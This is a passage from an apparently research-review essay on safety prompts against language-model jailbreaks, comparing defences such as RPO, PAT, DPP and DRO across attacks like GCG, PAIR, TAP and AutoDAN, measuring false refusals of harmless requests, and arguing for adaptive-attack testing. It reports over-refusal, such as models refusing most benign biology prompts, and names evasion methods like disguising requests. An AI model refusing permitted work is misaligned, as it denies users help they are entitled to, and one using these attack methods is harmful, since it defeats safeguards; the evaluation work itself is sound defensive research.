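On GPT-4, the suffix cut PAIR's success by 44 points on JailbreakBench and by 2.6 points on HarmBench. If JailbreakBench is treated as the familiar test, the generalisation gap is about 25 points. This understates the loss of protection, because PAIR was already less successful on HarmBench without the suffix.

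Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker HarmBench results in general to new attacks and new behaviours. New attacks can't explain the figures for PAIR, which was one of the three attacks in RPO's search. At least three other things differed between the tests:

- The behaviours were different. HarmBench includes copyright infringement and requests that refer to a particular user's situation, and RPO's training requests covered neither.
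- The judge was different, with LlamaGuard scoring JailbreakBench and a purpose-trained classifier scoring HarmBench.
- The attack prompts were probably different too, since Zhou and colleagues used the test cases and jailbreak prompts supplied with each benchmark.

RPO's training requests came from AdvBench, which is also the source of 18 JailbreakBench requests. This overlap can explain only part of the difference. If the suffix had worked only on those 18 requests, it would have cut success by at most 18 points, but it cut success by 44.

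HarmBench's behaviours and judge are probably not the full explanation either. With both unchanged, the suffix cut GCG's success against GPT-4 from 22.3% to 9.0% but barely worked against PAIR. Perhaps GCG's strings are so fragile that any extra tokens would spoil some of them, whereas PAIR's ordinary prose still works. Replacing the suffix with 20 random tokens would test this. Scoring both sets of answers with both judges would show how much the judge contributed.

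### New disguises

To isolate the effect of disguise, a test has to keep the harmful requests similar and change the attack. Xiong and colleagues did this with AdvBench. They generated attack prompts against undefended models and then replayed them with each defence in place. One of their attacks, TAP, works like PAIR but explores several rewrites at each step and discards the weakest. The success rates on Llama-2 were:

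| Defence | Base64 | Examples of compliance | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | TAP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 69% | 64% | 55% | 10% | 12% | 51.5% |
| RPO | 0% | 42% | 28% | 19% | 6% | 6% | 16.8% |
| Goal prioritisation | 0% | 2% | 52% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 10.0% |
| Self-reminder | 3% | 29% | 0% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 6.3% |
| DPP | 1% | 0% | 10% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 3.8% |

Goal prioritisation failed about 2% of the time against the other attacks here, but 52% of the time against AutoDAN. The self-reminder was similarly weak against prompts containing examples of compliance. Protection against several attacks is therefore weak evidence of protection against a new one, even when the underlying requests are similar.

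DPP had the lowest average attack success rate, but the attacks it was weakest against changed when Xiong and colleagues repeated the search from other starting prompts. Across three runs, the attack with examples of compliance succeeded 0%, 17% and 9% of the time, and AutoDAN succeeded 10%, 1% and 0%. Many differences between methods in the table are no larger than these differences between runs of DPP. Xiong and colleagues used only 50 requests for PAIR and TAP, so a rate of 2% for those attacks is a single request.

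The written prompts did much worse on Mistral's model, which has weaker safety training:

| Defence | Base64 | Examples of compliance | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | TAP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Meta's default prompt | 74% | 47% | 97% | 30% | 50% | 18% | 52.7% |
| Self-reminder | 55% | 27% | 88% | 51% | 42% | 26% | 48.2% |
| DRO | 56% | 8% | 76% | 28% | 2% | 0% | 28.3% |
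| Goal prioritisation | 3% | 44% | 39% | 3% | 30% | 14% | 22.2% |
| DPP | 0% | 1% | 3% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 2.0% |

DRO looks less robust here than in its original tests. With DRO in place, this version of Mistral's model complied with only 1% of the requests carrying GCG strings in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, but GCG succeeded 28% of the time in Xiong and colleagues' experiment. Zheng and colleagues' strings came from Llama-2, while Xiong and colleagues generated theirs directly against the undefended target. The two papers also used different judges.

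DPP's 2.0% is hard to trust because Xiong and colleagues counted any answer containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry", "cannot" or "illegal" as a refusal. Their patch for Mistral includes an instruction to begin some replies with "I'm sorry". If the model apologised and then gave the harmful answer, the reply would still count as a successful defence. Zheng and colleagues had seen models do this, which is one reason they used a classifier to judge replies to harmful requests.

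PAT faced a harder test of new disguises than DPP in one respect, because its search used a single attack. Zhou and colleagues doubted that training on GCG alone would transfer well. Mo and colleagues then tested PAT on AdvBench with four attacks that its search hadn't included: AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP and examples of compliance. RPO's HarmBench test also had four new attacks, so the averages for new attacks can be set side by side:

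| Model | RPO on HarmBench, before and after | PAT on AdvBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (13B for RPO, 7B for PAT) | 43.0% → 31.9% | 65.5% → 2.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.2% → 2.0% | 31.8% → 1.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 21.1% → 18.0% | 29.8% → 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 14.8% → 13.5% | 17.8% → 1.0% |

PAT's results are evidence against Zhou and colleagues' worry, at least for requests like those in AdvBench. They don't show that PAT transfers better than RPO, because RPO was tested on new attacks and new topics together, whereas PAT's test requests came from the same collection as its training requests. Ranking the two methods would require testing both on the same requests, with the same attacks and judge.

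The self-reminder, a simple written prompt, also came close to PAT in some of these tests. On Llama-2, the five attacks had an average success rate of 1.4% with the self-reminder and 0.8% with PAT. Mo and colleagues report that the self-reminder failed completely on Vicuna, but their table gives exactly the same rate with and without it for all five attacks. Five exact matches are so unlikely that a mistake in the table is a better explanation.

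Mo and colleagues also tested PAT against five older jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and none succeeded more than 4% of the time. On GPT-3.5, PAT cut the success rate of requests in Base64 from 32% to 2%, compared with 13% for the self-reminder. It cut the success rate of requests in Bengali from 13% to zero. Mo and colleagues suggest that PAT's prefix works across languages because it is gibberish instead of English. The prefix may also make the model refuse unusual-looking messages, and tests using only harmful requests can't distinguish between these explanations.

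Sysformer, the network that rewrites the system prompt for each message, did not transfer to new kinds of jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues added six kinds to its training set. Four of the five models, all but Phi-3.5-mini, then refused almost all jailbreaks, including kinds Sysformer hadn't trained on.

Some of the "unseen" jailbreaks closely resembled the training ones, though. The paper describes 16 attacks, but its appendix lists 14, eight of them outside the training set. Three of these eight use persuasion, like one of the training attacks, and a fourth is another version of GCG. Others are more distinct, such as removing the vowels from a request or splitting sensitive words into pieces. Successful defence against those would be better evidence of transfer, but Sharma and colleagues report combined results for the unseen attacks.

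*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 guardrails, meaning defences placed outside the model, on a broad range of harmful and harmless datasets. On out-of-domain data, simple baselines were competitive with many of the most advanced methods, which is a reason for caution about elaborate defences. Zizzo and colleagues attribute this result to the narrow range of jailbreaks that developers use to build defences. This is indirect evidence about safety prompts, but several of the optimised prompts have the same weakness.

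Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten classifiers that screen messages. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and only 33.8% on new ones. These figures imply that only about a tenth of the test prompts were new, so the poor result on them had little effect on the overall score. Another classifier, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, had a gap of only 6.5 points. Young suspects that some classifiers had been trained on the public prompts. A 20-token safety prompt has much less capacity to memorise a benchmark, but the model it is given to may have been trained on that benchmark.

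### New models

Text prompts can be reused on other models, and RPO's suffix often worked on models it wasn't optimised for. On JailbreakBench, it cut PAIR's success rate from 68% to 4% on Qwen-1.5-14B. The rate also fell substantially on Vicuna and the GPT models.

The RPO suffix did much worse against hand-written jailbreaks, even though the search had included them. Their success rate fell only from 79% to 70% on Vicuna and from 58% to 45% on Qwen. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna's lack of safety training made it less responsive to the suffix. Running the search on Llama-2 probably mattered too, because those jailbreaks never worked on that model and so provided little signal for improving the suffix. A developer who wants a prompt to transfer may need to optimise it on a model that the training attacks can defeat.

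Adding a few examples to the input, with no optimisation, did better in that case, reducing the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks on Vicuna to 41%. It also came close to RPO against PAIR on GPT-4, where the attack succeeded on 10 of 100 requests, compared with 6 of 100 under RPO.

Optimising a suffix on the target model doesn't guarantee success either. Xiong and colleagues took a suffix that Zhou and colleagues had released for Starling-7B, another open-weight model, and tested it on that model. It reduced GCG's success rate from 100% to 78%, but AutoDAN's only from 99% to 98%. This fits the idea that these suffixes mostly strengthen an existing tendency to refuse.

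Mo and colleagues tested PAT's transfer more systematically by making a prefix on each of four open-weight models and trying each prefix on all four. Every combination reduced attack success substantially. For instance, a prefix made on Llama-3-8B cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 92% to 2%. Prefixes worked best on the model they were made on, and transferred particularly well between Llama-2 and Llama-3, perhaps because the two have similar designs and training data.

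The prefix tested on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was made on two sizes of Vicuna. The GCG and AutoDAN attack strings also came from Vicuna models, so in those tests both the defence and the attacks were transferred. PAIR provides a better test because it needs only ordinary access to the target. With the prefix, its success rate against GPT-4 fell from 34% to 2%. On HarmBench, RPO barely reduced a similar starting rate of 33.8%, but the difference may again reflect the benchmarks more than the two methods.

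Sharma and colleagues trained a separate Sysformer network for each model, so they tested whether the training procedure works on several models, not whether a trained network transfers between them. On JailbreakBench, the refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 10% to 90% on Phi-3.5-mini but fell from 100% to 90% on Llama-2, which also refused far fewer harmless requests. Each of these percentages is based on only 30 harmful requests.

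### When a test set can't show transfer

The main results for PAT, DPP and Sysformer come from tests on requests from the same collections used for training, so they don't show how well these defences handle requests from other sources. Xiong and colleagues also don't state that they kept DPP's training and test requests separate. They sampled 100 of AdvBench's 520 requests for training and used the first 100 to test most attacks. About 19 requests would appear in both sets if the training sample was random, and all 100 would if they used the first 100 for training too.

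The separate test on JailbreakBench is more informative, although some of its requests also come from AdvBench. On Mistral's model, attack success was 41% with no defence, 22% with Meta's default prompt, 8% with the self-reminder and 1% with DPP. It was also 1% with goal prioritisation, a human-written prompt. The attack prompts came from a set made for Vicuna-13B, because JailbreakBench had none for this version of Mistral's model.

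Exact overlap between training and test requests is a smaller concern for RPO. Its training used 25 random AdvBench requests, and JailbreakBench includes 18 requests from AdvBench, so on average fewer than one would appear in both. Near-duplicates and similarly worded requests could still make the test easier than an independent one.

The second problem is saturation, where the undefended model already refuses almost everything. In Xiong and colleagues' test, the JailbreakBench attacks on Llama-2 succeeded 0% of the time with or without a defence. Zhou and colleagues report that RPO transferred to every HarmBench attack on every model, but AutoDAN's success rate against Llama-2 was 0.0% before they added the suffix. Neither Llama-2 result is evidence for or against transfer.

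Whole benchmarks are now saturated, even with models from 2024. Bayoumi and colleagues measured undefended rates of only 0.7% on AdvBench and 2.2% on JailbreakBench, so even a perfect defence could lower them by no more than that. An 80% chance of detecting that a prompt halves the 2.2% rate would require about 2,100 requests with the prompt and 2,100 without it, but JailbreakBench has only 100. About 100 of each would be enough at the 34.0% rate they measured for Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench.

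Attacks on HarmBench therefore succeeded often enough for a reduction to be measurable, and both the self-reminder and spotlighting transferred to it. On Qwen2.5-7B, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate was 18.9% to 28.4% with the self-reminder and 28.9% to 39.5% without a defence. These tests are more recent than those of the five optimised prompts, but they cover only small models and prompts that were written rather than optimised.

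A weak attack can produce the same misleading result as a saturated benchmark. The papers disagree widely about how often the same two attacks beat Llama-2-7B with no defence:

| Test | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, AdvBench | 2% | Not tested |
| Zhou and colleagues, JailbreakBench | 2% | 4% |
| Zhou and colleagues, HarmBench | 31.9% | 9.4% |
| Mo and colleagues, AdvBench | 36% | 60% |
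| Xiong and colleagues, AdvBench | 55% | 10% |

Requests, judges, attack settings and smaller details varied between papers. Xiong and colleagues found that GCG's success rate against Llama-2 fell from 55% to 36% when they included a system prompt while testing the attack. A 2% attack success rate with a defence is therefore weak evidence that the defence works unless the same paper reports a much higher rate without it.

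A low success rate for attack prompts taken from another model may mean that the attacks transferred badly, not that the defence transferred well. For example, Bayoumi and colleagues took attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen2.5-7B and tried each one once on Llama-3.1-8B with the same defence. Only 7% worked.

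## The cost in refused harmless requests and weaker answers

A safety prompt applies to every conversation, and most users aren't attackers. The prompt therefore has to transfer to harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so that the model still answers harmless requests the developer never tested.

The same prompt can cause few extra refusals on one set of harmless requests and many on another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, added a short reminder to Qwen3-8B's system prompt that told the model not to answer questions that violate regulations. The false refusal rate rose from 3.2% to 4.8% on XSTest and from 15.1% to 40.9% on the hard part of OR-Bench.

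How often a model refuses harmless requests also depends on the topic. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models, partly on ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements about demographic groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless statements overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. An older Llama model refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

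### The trade-off as a curve

Each defence can be drawn as a point on a graph, with the share of harmless requests refused on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful requests refused on the vertical axis. The best position is the top left corner. If a prompt makes a model more cautious without making it better at telling the two kinds apart, the point moves up and to the right along a curve. Gupta and Tanwisuth draw the curve from their signal detection model:

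$$H = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(FA) + d'\big)$$

Here *FA* and *H* are the horizontal and vertical positions, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Two values of *d′* give these curves:

| Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused, *d′* = 2.4 | Harmful requests refused, *d′* = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53% | 75% |
| 7% | 82% | 94% |
| 20% | 94% | 98% |

A prompt that only adds general caution moves the model down a column, so attack success falls but false refusals rise. Better discrimination between harmful and harmless requests would move the model to the right-hand column, where it refuses more harmful requests at the same false-refusal rate. The curves are idealised, since Gupta and Tanwisuth fitted them to a handful of prompts per model instead of measuring each point.

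If one defence refuses more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than another, it is better for any developer. If it refuses more of both, the refusal rates alone don't show which defence is better. The developer can compare *d′*, or adjust one prompt until the false refusal rates match and then compare attack success.

The best point on the curve depends on how many requests are harmful and how much harm they could do. Suppose that 1,000 of every million requests are harmful. On the *d′* = 2.4 curve, raising the false refusal rate from 7% to 20% stops about 120 more harmful requests and refuses about 130,000 more harmless ones. That might be worth it for a service that could help someone make a pathogen, but hardly for one whose worst output is mildly offensive text.

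Different models lie on different curves, so a model that refuses a lot isn't necessarily safe. Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas audited, false refusals and harmful answers were almost uncorrelated (*r* = −0.03). Five of the models did as follows on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
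| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen beats Llama and Airavata on both measures. DeepSeek and Falcon each beat Qwen on one measure and lose to it on the other, so the choice among those three depends on which mistakes matter more. The false refusal rates are the more reliable column, because the two language models used as judges mostly agreed about refusals but often disagreed about which answers were harmful.

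### How many more harmless requests a prompt refuses

In Zheng and colleagues' tests, Meta's default safety prompt raised false refusals from 4% to 21% in Llama-2 and from 6% to 20% in CodeLlama. None of the other six models went above 8%. The prompt therefore raised false refusals most in the two models that gained least from it, since they already answered almost no harmful questions without it. A harmless request again counted as refused if the model refused it in even one of 20 answers, so a user who asked once would have met fewer refusals.

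DRO, which trains the prompt to make models less likely to refuse harmless questions, reduced false refusals. On 100 new harmless questions, the average false refusal rate across the eight models was 7.1% with Meta's prompt and 2.0% after DRO had optimised it. DRO also lowered compliance with harmful requests. Llama-2 still refused 5% of the harmless questions with DRO, compared with 19% with Meta's prompt and 1% with no prompt. The new questions were as plainly harmless as the training ones, so the result doesn't show how DRO handles borderline requests.

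Bayoumi and colleagues used XSTest, which is a harder test for the model. Its unsafe half also shows whether the extra caution catches more harmful requests:

| Model and defence | Safe requests refused | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 8.0% | 96.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, self-reminder | 22.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, spotlighting | 13.6% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 9.6% | 88.5% |
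| Qwen2.5-7B, self-reminder | 10.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, spotlighting | 12.4% | 89.5% |

The self-reminder nearly tripled false refusals on Llama. Calculated from the refusal rates, *d′* is about 3.2 without the reminder and 3.1 with it, while the criterion falls from −0.20 to −0.79. The reminder almost entirely made Llama more inclined to refuse, with little change in how well it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

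On Qwen, the reminder barely affected either rate. Bayoumi and colleagues calculate that, against an attacker with ten attempts, the reminder lowered attack success on this model by 11.7 points for each percentage point of false refusals it added, compared with 6.3 points for spotlighting. The 11.7 figure is fragile because the reminder caused only three more refusals among 250 safe requests, and another three would have halved it.

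The reminder caused fewer false refusals than the other prompt on Qwen but many more on Llama, where the two prompts worked about equally well against fixed harmful requests. A developer therefore has to measure false refusals on the model that will use the prompt. The rates reported here are much higher than ordinary users would see, because XSTest's safe requests are designed to provoke refusals.

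System prompts that emphasise safety fairly consistently increase false refusals. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) compared prompts that put helpfulness first, weighed it equally with safety, or put safety first. Those that emphasised safety led to more false refusals on XSTest, OR-Bench and a similar set called OKTest.

*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that these tests count refusals one request at a time and don't check whether a harmless rewording changes the answer. Two models with the same false refusal rate could therefore feel very different to use if one refuses a topic consistently and the other refuses it only when it is phrased in certain ways.

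### False refusals in newer models

Newer models still refuse harmless requests, at least in sensitive fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts about biological research, including 12 benign ones that were each tried five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the benign prompts 91.7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7% of the time. Because there were only 12, these rates could change a lot with different prompts.

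The effect of framing varied widely between models. Across the whole benchmark, one alternative framing of the prompts raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7%, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 stayed between 94.4% and 100% under every framing. These figures include harmful prompts and don't isolate the effect of a safety prompt. They do show that a model can already refuse so often in one field that extra caution could barely raise its refusal rate.

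On general requests, recent models may have better curves than the small models in most of these studies, which would let them refuse more harmful requests before false refusals become common. Gupta and Tanwisuth estimate a *d′* of 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra, 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, against 1.79 for Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison is rough because they tested the commercial models on only a few XSTest requests, but tested Llama on HarmBench as well.

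### Answers that are worse without being refusals

A prompt can also make answers worse without causing a refusal. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, prompts that told the model to clarify unclear requests raised the share of replies that were clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4%. They count such a reply as a success when calculating the false refusal rate, although a user with a clear request would find it annoying.

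Researchers often measure answer quality with a win rate. A language model compares the defended model's answer to an ordinary instruction with an answer from a fixed reference model, and the win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the defended model wins. Xiong and colleagues report these rates, from a test called AlpacaEval:

| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.37 | 90.31 |
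| Self-reminder | 64.84 | 88.82 |
| Goal prioritisation | 34.29 | 56.59 |
| Meta's default prompt | Not tested | 84.97 |
| RPO | 79.23 | Not tested |
| DPP | 82.98 | 75.06 |

Goal prioritisation was among the more effective written defences against jailbreaks, but it reduced the share of comparisons Llama-2 won from four in five to one in three, a drop few developers would accept. The self-reminder lowered Llama-2's win rate by about 17 points and that of Mistral's model by less than two, another sign that the loss depends heavily on the model.

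DPP's result for Llama-2, which shows no drop in win rate, comes from the best of three starting prompts. The other two gave win rates of 74.63 and 70.65, so the average drop across all three was about five points. On Mistral's model, DPP lowered the win rate by 15 points, which Xiong and colleagues consider justified by the much lower attack success.

Zheng and colleagues also used AlpacaEval, with 100 instructions. Meta's default prompt lowered Llama-2's win rate from 66 to 47, and DRO raised it to 54. Across all eight models, the win rate averaged 62.5 with the written prompt, 63.5 with DRO, and 56.3 with ordinary prompt tuning. DRO's one-point gain on so few instructions is too small to count as an improvement, but it suggests that DRO did no serious damage.

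A win rate doesn't show whether an answer lost because the model refused, made a mistake or wrote something the judge found dull. The judge can also be wrong. Most of the instructions are everyday ones, so the test is a poor measure of how the model handles harmless requests that look suspicious.

MT-Bench has the same limitation. It uses two-turn conversations on subjects such as writing, reasoning and coding, and a language model scores the answers out of 10. Zhou and colleagues found that RPO's suffix lowered the score from 9.32 to 9.20 on GPT-4 and from 6.18 to 6.05 on Llama-2. Scores fell further on GPT-3.5 (8.32 to 7.81) and Vicuna (6.57 to 5.96). The suffix took Vicuna from above undefended Llama-2 to below it. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by at most two percentage points.

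Zhou and colleagues report that the suffix doesn't cause unnecessary refusals, but they give no false refusal rate, and neither test would reveal many refusals of borderline requests. They noticed that the model sometimes mentions the gibberish suffix, mainly when the instruction is short. They suggest adding the suffix only to longer messages, since strong attacks tend to be long. An attacker who learned the rule could look for a short attack.

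### Whether a prompt can replace safety training

Safety training also causes false refusals, so a system prompt could be better if it gave similar protection with fewer side effects. A student experiment for CS 2881r, Harvard's course on AI alignment and safety, tested this with two reasoning models of about 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B had little safety training, while RealSafe-R1-8B had extra training to refuse harmful requests.

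The student wrote three system prompts. The minimal prompt asked in a few sentences for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant that refuses unsafe requests briefly. The principles prompt listed eight general values, such as respect for privacy. The rules prompt had about thirty lines of specific instructions on subjects such as weapons, fraud and medical advice. The student tested each model in eight set-ups, covering every combination of the three prompts and no system prompt.

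Each run used 400 requests from OR-Bench: 150 ordinary borderline requests and 50 hard ones that the model should answer, and 200 toxic ones that it should refuse. Each run also included 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to check whether the prompts damaged general ability. The student did three runs, each with fresh samples.

Every system prompt greatly increased DeepSeek's refusals of toxic requests. With suitable prompts, DeepSeek came within 5% of RealSafe's refusal rate on those requests, while wrongly refusing about half as many of the hard but harmless requests and a fifth to a tenth as many of the ordinary borderline ones. RealSafe refused 98% to 100% of the hard harmless requests. The minimal prompt caused more false refusals on DeepSeek than the longer prompts did, perhaps because it left more to the model's judgement, but it did not do so on GPT-4o. Both 8B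 models scored highest on MMLU-Pro with the minimal prompt.

The comparison has serious limits. False refusal rates varied widely across three runs, each with only 50 hard requests. The two models were also built on different base models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, so training may not explain the whole difference between them. DeepSeek often ran out of tokens before answering the MMLU-Pro questions, so the two models' scores on that test can't be compared. It is also easy to improve on a model that refuses nearly every hard harmless request.

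The argument that prompting can replace safety training needs four premises:

1. The model can already recognise harmful requests and refuse them, so an instruction is enough to bring out that behaviour.
2. With a good prompt, it refuses about as many harmful requests as a safety-trained model.
3. It refuses fewer harmless requests than the safety-trained model.
4. Its refusals also hold up against users who try to get around the prompt.

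The premise about recognition fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that models already separate plainly harmful from plainly harmless questions, but it is weaker for borderline or disguised requests. Prompts hardly changed *d′* in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, so training or replacing a model that discriminates poorly would probably help more than improving its prompt.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence on the two premises about refusal rates, because they compared a prompt with several kinds of safety training on the same base models. For Qwen3-8B, the averages over five sets of harmful requests and five sets of harmless ones were:

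| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe answers to harmful requests | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt or extra training | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| Short safety prompt | 84.2% | 12.7% |
| SafeChain training | 71.8% | 5.3% |
| STAR-1 training | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| STAR-1 training with more harmless examples | 84.7% | 15.2% |
| Wang and colleagues' training | 99.0% | 4.3% |

The short prompt did about as well as STAR-1 training with more harmless examples and caused slightly fewer false refusals, so a one-sentence prompt can match some safety training on these tests. But Wang and colleagues' training beat the prompt by a wide margin on both measures, so the student's result doesn't extend to safety training in general.

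That margin is probably somewhat inflated. Safety classifiers from the same family, Qwen3Guard, supplied rewards during training and judged the final answers. The training data also included harmless requests from OR-Bench, which was one of the tests. The trained model can also choose to look up a written list of safety rules, so its success comes from both training and written instructions.

The premise about determined users has the least support. All of the student's toxic requests were plainly worded, with no jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues included fixed jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak set. The share of safe answers to these was 32.5% with no defence, 60.3% with the short prompt and 96.9% with their training. Neither experiment tested attacks that adapt to the defence.

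*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a more suitable graph for this question. It plots the share of harmless requests that a model answers against how often the model withstands PAIR and GCG attacks on HarmBench requests. The paper uses the graph to compare training methods. Plotting a prompted and a safety-trained version of the same base model on it would test the argument much more directly.

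## How to test a defence against an adaptive attacker

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker chooses or revises in response to the particular defence it faces. Let *q* be a harmful request, *d* the defence, and *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on the replies the attacker has seen so far. The prompts in the two kinds of test are then

$$\text{static: } x = a(q) \qquad\qquad \text{adaptive: } x_t = a\big(q,\ k(d),\ r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}\big)$$

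where *k*(*d*) is whatever the attacker knows about the defence. In a static evaluation, the prompts would be exactly the same if the developer had never added the defence.

Several other kinds of test are easy to mistake for adaptive ones:

- **A new attack** is one that the developer didn't use to build the defence. It may still ignore the defence. Xiong and colleagues, for example, generated their attack prompts against undefended models and then replayed them.
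- **A strong generic attack**, such as GCG with its published settings, may search hard, but nobody has changed it to suit the defence. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, warn that researchers tuned such settings on earlier defences, so the attack may work badly or fail against a new one.
- **A repeated attack** sends the same prompt many times. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Llama-2-7B 50 plain harmful requests. It gave no harmful answers when asked once, but after 100 tries at each request, a language-model judge had found a harmful answer to half of them. Not a word of the requests had changed.

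Some attacks are only partly adaptive. PAIR revises its prompts based on the defended model's replies, so it is adaptive when researchers run it directly against the defence. But its overall strategy is the same for every defence, so it is a weak test.

### From cryptography to language models

Cryptographers have long assumed that the attacker knows how a system works and lacks only the key. This assumption is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after the cryptographer who stated it in 1883. Formal definitions of security also cover every possible attacker with a given amount of computing power.

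Machine-learning researchers came to the same view through adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as slightly altered images, that a classifier mislabels. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner circumvented seven of the nine defences they examined from one year of ICLR, a leading conference. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) later reported that the share of defence papers that included adaptive testing rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

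Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they picked, even though almost all had come with adaptive tests. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. The defenders had often made the mistake of reusing an attack adapted to an earlier defence. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

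Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that language-model researchers then forgot the lesson and mostly tested defences on old jailbreak prompts, or on generic attacks with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to 12 defences, including RPO, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They also note that algorithms using little computing power attack image classifiers better than any person could, but that skilled people still found language-model jailbreaks that automated attacks missed. A thorough test therefore needs human attackers too.

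NIST has given similar advice for prompt injections that hijack AI agents. It says that evaluations "need to be adaptive" and that allowing several attempts may be more realistic.

### Why a low score on fixed attacks is not enough

The argument against relying on static scores has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers choose their inputs after the developer has fixed the defence.
2. An attacker needs only one input that works, so what matters is the best input they can find.
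3. An average over a fixed set of prompts puts no upper limit on how well the best input works.
4. Therefore, a low success rate on a fixed set doesn't show that the defence resists adaptive attackers.

The premise about averages is easiest to see in symbols. Let *c* be the judge and *f*_d the defended model, and let *X*_B(*i*) be all the prompts that an attacker with budget *B* could find for request *i*. Ignoring the randomness in the model's replies, the two scores are

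$$S(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_d(x_i),\, y_i\big), \qquad A_B(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{x \in X_B(i)} c\big(f_d(x),\, y_i\big)$$

If the attacker could also have found the fixed prompts, *A*_B is at least as large as *S*, and it can be as high as 100% even when *S* is low. A defence with a high static score is therefore weak, and one with a low static score may be too.

Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who knew where to look could break the system every time.

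The attacker may not always move last, because a developer can rewrite a safety prompt in minutes. An attacker who breaks one prompt may soon face another. This is an advantage over defences that need retraining, but it only helps if the developer notices the attack, and attackers can attack the new prompt too.

A more common objection is that real attackers have limited time and patience. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. Many developers would settle for a defence that makes most people give up. This is reasonable, and Nasr and colleagues themselves accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. However, it's a reason to measure how success grows with effort, which a single static score can't show. Two invented defences illustrate the problem:

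| Invented defence | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks always work on a tenth of requests and never on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Each attempt has a 10% chance on every request | 10% | 65% | Almost 100% |

A test with one attempt per request can miss differences in how often an attacker succeeds after repeated attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that making Llama 2's sampling more random mostly left the average success rate for a single attempt at about 20%. But the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose, because fewer requests had almost no chance of working.

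One expert may spend a week finding a jailbreak that thousands of people can then copy from social media in seconds. So a developer who expects attackers to make little effort should still look at the high-effort end of the curve.

The other objection to adaptive tests is that they are less reproducible than fixed ones. Two teams that run the same fixed prompts on the same model, with the same settings and judge, should get similar numbers. An adaptive result depends on the attacker's skill, so a failed attack may only mean that the attacker wasn't very good. Nasr and colleagues accept this, and hold that an evaluation can never prove that a defence is robust, only fail to prove that it is broken.

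It is best to publish both the static and the adaptive score. The static score is useful for checking whether an update has made a prompt worse, or for comparing two prompts with little compute. Developers who claim that a defence resists determined attackers should support the claim with the adaptive score. They should also release the defence, which for a safety prompt is usually a paragraph of text, so that other people can try to break it.

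### What an evaluation has to state

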